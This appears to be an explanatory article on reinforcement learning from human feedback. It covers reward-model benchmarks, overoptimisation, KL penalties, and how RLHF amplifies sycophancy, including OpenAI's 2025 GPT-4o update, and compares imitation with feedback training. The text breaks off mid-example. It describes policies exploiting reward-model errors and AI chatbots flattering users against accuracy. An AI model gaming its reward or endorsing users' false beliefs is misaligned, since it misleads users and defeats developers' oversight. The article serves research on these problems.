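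A reward score thus depends partly on human judgement and partly on the pretrained model, which shapes the score where the comparisons provide no evidence. This is often useful. A reward model trained on one warning about ibuprofen can give a high score to a good warning about another drug only because its pretraining included medical information. But the reward model also gets values from the pretrained model in this way, so a developer who chooses Llama over Gemma for its performance also selects values that no annotator chose.

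### What benchmark scores predict

The basic test of a reward model is how often it agrees with people on comparisons it did not see in training. Public benchmarks standardise this test, although many also use answers that are objectively right or wrong. Problems soon emerged with RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark. Skywork had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

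*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. One section instead uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model does not strongly favour one of them. The best model in the paper, an eight-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

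General-purpose chatbots can also act as judges. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several on an easier version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per question. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored between 91% and 94%. On a collection of real human preferences, none of the judges they tested agreed with people more than 70% of the time, though a score near 100% is unrealistic there because people disagree with one another. Newer benchmarks cover harder material, such as the long research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026).

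How well these scores predict a trained policy's quality depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and performance on other tasks.

The relationship was much weaker under PPO training. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark all brought the policy to around 60 if they came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When the reward model came from a different line, results dropped sharply, and some of the benchmark's top scorers barely helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers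 to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also found reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. They then trained two copies of the same policy, using a different judge to supply the reward for each. One copy kept improving, while the other's performance on independent tests collapsed.

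The difference showed up in the judges' reasons. In an example from the paper, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly picks the kinder reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. On one benchmark, the bad judge gave reasons that missed the point for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the better one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and did the marking, so the exact percentages depend on that one model. A judge's written reasons also may not be what produced its verdict, and two judges are too few to prove the cause. But a policy trained on rewards from a judge that favors bullet points can raise its reward by writing more of them, and the reward rose steadily in both training runs.

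## What happens when a model is trained hard against the score?

A benchmark measures how accurate a reward model is on average, but training moves a policy towards the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated outputs are more common at the highest scores than they are overall.

Suppose each score is an output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average is then only one point better in quality, on average, because the other point is error. Training against this score raises quality by less than it raises the score, but more training still helps. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as errors being larger near the top of the scale.

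*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how much errors in scoring the best outputs matter. In this model, the true quality of the base policy's outputs and the scores they receive are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the reward model may rank the outputs in the wrong order. The table uses the paper's formula to give the chance that an output from the trained policy is better than one from the base policy. It compares a correct score with one that ranks the worse half of outputs correctly but reverses the order of the better half.

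| KL weight λ | Correct score | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 55% |

In each row, both policies are equally far from the base policy. The faulty score orders 75% of random pairs correctly, but without a KL penalty, the policy trained on it would produce only outputs of median quality and win 50% of the time.

A score's overall accuracy at ordering pairs of outputs can be very misleading about the results of hard training. A score that reversed the order of only the best tenth of outputs would still order 99% of pairs correctly, but hard training would stop at the 90th percentile of quality. A score that ranked the best tenth correctly and reversed the order of the rest would order only 19% of pairs correctly, but hard training would still find the best output.

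### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher learned reward stops meaning better outputs. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a fixed "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

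The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score was close to

- d(b − c × d) for best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks the best of n outputs;
- d(b − c × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants b and c depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = b/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = exp(b/c − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

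Larger proxies had a smaller c, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The team had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner.

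Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The experiment probably leaves out part of the problem, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. With human annotators, a policy can also exploit the difference between what people choose and what they want.

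### What later work changed

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve fitted much better than a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the fall in judged quality and may have made it worse.

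Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the average gain over the base policy is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to the base policy cannot select very strongly. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s is about s√(2 log n) above average. If every output is relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the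 second limit by 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but M and √M fitted far worse. The pattern held when the gold model's choices were random enough to change a third of the labels. They conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow with log M. They have not yet tested this with human labels or by training a policy, since they only selected or reweighted outputs of a fixed one.

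### When a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. When the policy had moved the same distance from its starting point, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings, so the disagreement remains open.

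A penalty on distance from the base policy also does little against bad habits that policy already has. If half of its answers open with flattery, a policy that always does so but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence from it of only log 2, or 0.69. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this kind of collapse onto "shortcut" outputs already present in the reference policy. A very large penalty holds back useful changes along with the shortcuts.

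*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that one output in a million from the base policy is worthless but scores 1,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If a worthless output that scores a million turns up once in a trillion, producing it once in 100,000 times also gains 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.00015. With heavy-tailed errors, policies can therefore reach arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small divergence, while their outputs are on average no better than the base policy's.

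With light tails, extreme scores are too rare for a policy to raise its average score much while staying close to the base model. For example, if the base model gave an output scoring 1,000 with probability exp(−1,000), a policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the divergence penalty's weight, λ, falls. They admit that the errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice.

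The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only sequences that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the score by less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of about 13. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. Capping the reward rules out this kind of failure.

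In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately created heavy tails by raising the size of a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order. Under a KL penalty, the policy's outputs improved and then collapsed, according to a stronger reward model not used in training. A penalty based on Rényi divergence kept quality much more stable. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while the order-2 Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios increase it much more. The order-2 Rényi divergence is about 4.6 in both of the examples with worthless outputs.

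These heavy tails were artificial, and the team does not claim that ordinary reward models have them. But they cite an attack that found nonsensical token sequences with abnormally high rewards, so light tails on ordinary text may not last once a policy searches for weaknesses.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Average quality can rise while a particular bad behaviour becomes more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact condition for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and they study the case where the belief is false.

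Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the best policy under the usual objective,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z.

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all under the base policy. Training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/λ)/Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/λ). The new average of g is therefore the base policy's average of g × exp(r/λ), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/λ), divided by Z. Since Z is positive, agreement grows exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) under the base policy. The same holds for any other behaviour g measures.

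For a yes-or-no behaviour, training multiplies the odds by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) among answers that agree and m₀ is the average among those that correct. Suppose that annotators choose agreement over correction 60% of the time and that all answers of each kind score the same. The reward gap is log 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power 1/λ. If the base policy agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees this often:

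| KL weight λ | Annotators favour agreement 60 to 40 | Annotators favour agreement 52 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 83% |

At λ = 0.2, the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The result also depends on how often the base policy agrees. With the same factor, a base policy that agrees 10% of the time ends up at 46%, and one that agrees 1% of the time ends up at 7%. Training therefore changes a model little if it already gives the correct answer with high probability.

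The exponential gives the highest scores so much weight that training can favor the kind of answer with the lower average score. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2.5. Corrections score higher on average, and mild training at λ = 1 reduces agreement from 50% to 44%. With harder training, agreement rises instead, to 68% at λ = 0.5 and 99% at λ = 0.2. A developer who tested only the mildly trained model would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

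When λ is large, average rewards do determine the direction. If a Bradley–Terry score fits people's choices exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because a few strongly preferred corrections can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. If no score fits exactly, the average log odds guarantee a positive gap only if they exceed an allowance for the reward model's error.

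### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer followed by "but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The corrections usually had the higher average score, but the agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of prompts.

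They then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one. The 30–40% figure is a share of prompts, and because the 64–64 split was artificial, it does not show how often a deployed chatbot would be sycophantic.

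Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

max{0, λ log(m₁/m₀)}.

In the 60-to-40 example, this is log 1.5, or about 0.41, for any value of λ. It cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 50%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The odds between any two agreeing answers, or between any two corrections, do not change.

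The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a base policy that is already sycophantic stays that way. It also requires a program that can recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them. A policy trained hard against that program may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective emphasis. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

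### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The theory holds only if the reward somewhere favours agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They looked for its source in existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

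A recent reanalysis makes the effect look smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's comparisons and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The 60-to-40 split is therefore best read as an illustration. Still, the last column of the table shows that a slight tilt can matter under strong optimisation, and an average over all prompts can hide a larger tilt on some of them.

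Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but chatbot users judge answers to their own prompts whenever they press the thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began returning to the previous version the next day.

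The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This fits the covariance condition, which applies to the total reward. Suppose that correcting a user scores 0.3 points higher than agreeing on the main signal, but 0.5 points lower on the ratings. The total reward is then higher for agreeing if the ratings have a weight above 0.6. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it changed several things at once, including memory and fresher data, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

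OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings and so tend to share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

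### Sycophancy in current models

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of sycophancy. In the study, 1,500 people stated which way they were leaning on a decision, then discussed it with a chatbot. The 30 tasks included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. It gave more supporting than opposing arguments in 23 of the 30 tasks and did the reverse in one.

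To see whether this was typical, they sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as theirs, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The study measured one-sided advice, often on questions with no right answer, so it doesn't show how often these models endorse a false claim. It also doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from other influences on the models.

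Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a version of their chatbot to be more sycophantic, which raised the difference from 29 points to 59. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though the last result was only marginally significant. If approval peaks at a moderate level of flattery, a reward that measured approval accurately would not favour more flattery than that. But a reward model trained mostly on mildly flattering answers may not have learned where the peak is.

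## How does learning from feedback differ from imitating people?

Training a model against a learned score brings risks that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies good answers, would avoid. Developers do it anyway, mainly because a model can learn things from judgements of answers that it can't learn from example answers.

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation. For every prompt x and every example answer y that a person wrote, training reduces

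−log π(y | x),

which raises the probability of that answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers itself, and training reduces the average of

−A(x, y) log π(y | x).

A is the advantage, which compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers that score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so in the simplest version their advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Imitation cannot directly discourage an answer, because none of its examples are marked as bad.

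*Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out that imitation also treats serious and trivial departures from an example alike. If the example says "at most three tablets", a model that gives "three" a 90% chance and "thirty" a 10% chance has the same loss on that word as a model that gives "three" 90% and "3" 10%.

Imitation also doesn't favour the better examples. If one example answer in ten contains a certain error, a perfect imitator makes the error 10% of the time. Suppose annotators prefer an answer without the error 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. The policy that maximises the usual RLHF objective then makes the error 1.5% of the time with a KL weight of 1, and 0.2% of the time with a weight of 0.5. A model trained on feedback can therefore do better than the people who wrote its examples, as long as annotators notice the error more reliably than writers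 avoid it.

However, feedback can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. A policy that solves a problem once in a million attempts has only a 1% chance of solving it in 10,000 attempts, whereas a single example supplies the solution immediately. This is one reason to start with imitation. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi's *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to decide which policies are worth exploring, then comparisons to choose among them. In simulated control tasks, the combination's total shortfall from the best policy was smaller than that of either method alone. The paper's theory assumes that the expert is already optimal, so it covers learning faster but not surpassing the expert.

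### How small mistakes compound

Imitation has another weakness in tasks with many steps, where each action affects what the learner sees next. Good drivers rarely leave the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back onto it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that one error can therefore lead to more, and that the guarantee on an imitator's performance worsens with the square of the number of steps.

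Suppose an imitator errs on 0.1% of steps while it is on the expert's path, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It then makes about 5 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps, and about 19 in a task of 200. If it could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. In general, if the imitator's error rate is ε in situations the expert meets, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

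Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner got into.
3. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

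With enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that learners met during training and u is the most that one mistake could add to the cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

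In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training, each about one lap long, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck right beside obstacles because it had no example to follow there, while the learner trained with DAgger got itself out.

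DAgger and RLHF both train the learner in situations that its own actions lead to. DAgger is still imitation and needs an expert who can supply the right action on demand, while RLHF only needs a person or a reward model to judge the result.

### Does the argument apply to text?

A language model generates each token based on the text it has already written. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats next-token training as a special case of imitation, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. But the argument from driving applies only partly to language models.

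Unlike a driver, who can steer back onto the road, a language model can only add text, so a mistake remains even if the model writes a correction. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that learning to recover from mistakes can explain the value of feedback for language models unless the models have some way to backtrack.

Quadratic growth is also not inevitable. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a proof by Foster and colleagues for the case where one of the candidate models matches the writers exactly. With N candidates and n example answers, next-token training then produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the writers is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. (The squared Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outputs.) This bound does not depend on the length of the answers. With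 a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the model's average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 would be at most 0.06 below the writers', with 99% confidence.

If no candidate matches the writers, length matters again. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the trained model's squared distance from the writers can then exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length of the answer. They also prove that no other objective built from token-by-token losses avoids this, including those used in online imitation. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even if the model's own mistakes never lead it into unfamiliar text. A prompt that turns up once in 1,000 can add at most 0.002 to the squared distance, but its contribution to the training loss can grow with the length of the answer. Training may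 then make the model fit the common prompts worse in order to fit the rare one. For a simple family of models, Jiang and colleagues reduce the factor to the square root of the length. They prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient method confined to that family can do better in general.

Researchers disagree about how much a language model's exposure to its own errors matters in practice. The case for training chatbots with feedback therefore rests more on experiments than on the theory of compounding error.

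### The early comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The feedback models started as these supervised models and were then trained further with RLHF. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size, and 23% of those the users wrote.

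The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. After the team corrected for length, annotators still preferred that feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. This is evidence that a model can surpass its demonstrators, though summaries people write quickly of their own posts are easy to improve on.

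The best-known InstructGPT result, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, says less about imitation than it seems to. That GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, with no training on either example answers or comparisons. Among models with 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred InstructGPT to

- the original GPT-3 85% of the time;
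- GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time;
- GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers about 73% of the time.

The last figure is the relevant one, and it is still a large advantage. But in both projects the feedback models had learned from the example answers as well as the comparisons, so they benefited from more human work. These experiments show that adding feedback to imitation helps, but not how much of the gain comes from using comparisons rather than examples and how much comes from the extra data.

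### Why bother with a reward model?

A cleaner experiment uses the same comparisons to test two methods, both of which can discourage bad answers. Offline training, such as DPO, fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. Online training instead fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses it to score outputs the policy has just written.

Swamy and colleagues point to academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online training consistently beats offline training. This seems surprising, because all of the reward model's information about people's preferences, beyond what it gained in pretraining, comes from the human preference data. Processing that data can lose information but never add any, so scoring a million new outputs adds no human judgement.

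They analyse the puzzle by describing RLHF as two projections. The first is the familiar step of finding the score that best fits people's choices. In the second, reinforcement learning finds the policy closest to the ideal one for that score, which the network may be unable to represent exactly. The two steps measure closeness in opposite directions. The first minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to choices that people made. The second minimises the divergence from the policy to the ideal policy, which penalises the policy for outputs that the ideal one would rarely give. DPO instead projects from the data to the policy in a single step.

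If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores, both routes lead to the same place. In DPO, a policy π implies the score λ log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the base policy. If the reward model's family contains exactly these scores, fitting it to the same comparisons gives the same best score. The ideal policy for a score r is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/λ), and substituting the implied score gives

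π₀ × exp(log(π/π₀)) = π.

Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that DPO already found. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the network can represent DPO's best policy.

Swamy and colleagues then came as close to these conditions as they could. They trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same network and using the same comparisons. They used DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline training by a roughly constant 10–12 percentage points as the team varied the amount of data. It also improved policies that had already finished offline training, without any new human labels.

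They tested several explanations:

| Proposed advantage of online training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the policy closer to the base policy | Use the same penalty for both methods | Online training still won |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of training examples by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Compare only outputs of the fine-tuned base policy | Online training still improved the offline policy |
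| Reward models judge unfamiliar outputs better | Compare them with the scores implied by DPO | They did, but they also judged familiar outputs better |

The last result doesn't explain why a reward model would learn more from the same comparisons, even about familiar kinds of output.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging text well often takes a simpler model than writing it well. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A reward model likewise only has to judge the finished text. Training a policy with DPO is more like learning to walk the maze, because the policy's score for a text is a sum over tokens, and the right probability for each token depends on everything that could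 follow it.

If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will tend to learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Online reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches all policies. The comparisons contain the same information in both cases, but online training uses it to choose among fewer policies. This advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy everywhere.

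In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's own size. The team also designed two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing:

- For two-word summaries, the policy makes so few choices that writing is hardly more complex than judging. Online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most.
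- For the other task, the team labelled pairs by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and with that knowledge, writing the best summary would be trivial. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline training brought a slight one, so there was still room to improve.

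These are good tests because they could have refuted the theory, but their results also fit other theories. Song and colleagues, whose work Swamy and colleagues discuss, proved that DPO needs comparisons that cover a wider range of outputs than online training does. DPO's loss is computed only on outputs in the data set, so an answer outside it can become more probable without raising the loss. Online training would eventually sample that answer and score it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, which makes them much easier to cover, so the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't predict the references would guide training poorly under any theory.

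Tang and colleagues offer another rival explanation, that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that nobody has identified how fresh samples would help when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. Their "online" version sampled only once, from the starting policy, so the advantage does not require constantly fresh outputs. But one of their results gives the rival explanations some support. When all the comparisons already came from the fine-tuned base policy, online training from that policy only matched offline training. It beat offline training only when it started from the offline-trained policy and sampled new outputs from it. The simplicity of judging and the source of the samples probably both matter. Swamy and colleagues say they haven't conclusively ruled out the other factors.

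### What happens to old skills?

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task, using dozens of training settings. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning without any KL penalty preserved much more of the model's performance on unrelated tests.

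They attribute this to how far each method moves the policy. Many policies can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting point because it reweights answers the model already gives. In a small experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. Suppose that, for an even digit, the network starts with a 40% chance of naming some even digit, including a 2% chance of naming 0. If training rules out the odd digits and keeps the even ones in their old proportions, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.9. If the network instead learns to imitate a teacher that always answers 0, the divergence is 3.9, though both policies are always right.

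In that experiment, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct answers closest to the starting policy and used them as examples. Supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore does not have to cause forgetting if the examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

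*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step.

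Both of these studies rewarded success at a task rather than human approval, and the older evidence from RLHF is less favourable. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human preferences made their models worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Mixing in ordinary pretraining text removed most of the loss, and annotators liked the outputs no less. A policy may stay closer to its starting point when it learns from its own outputs, but training it hard to maximise a reward model's score can still move it far from there.

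The evidence on new tasks is more encouraging. Models trained with human feedback on Reddit posts alone summarised news articles nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on news, when the summaries were of similar length. InstructGPT could often follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several recent studies in which reinforcement learning generalised beyond its training data better than supervised fine-tuning did.

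### Less varied answers

A perfect imitator gives different answers in the proportions in which people wrote them. Feedback training shifts probability towards whatever scores highest, even when the differences are tiny. Suppose the base policy has ten possible answers to a prompt, gives each 10% of the time, and their scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Annotators would barely distinguish neighbouring answers, choosing the better one 52% of the time. The ideal policy for these scores is:

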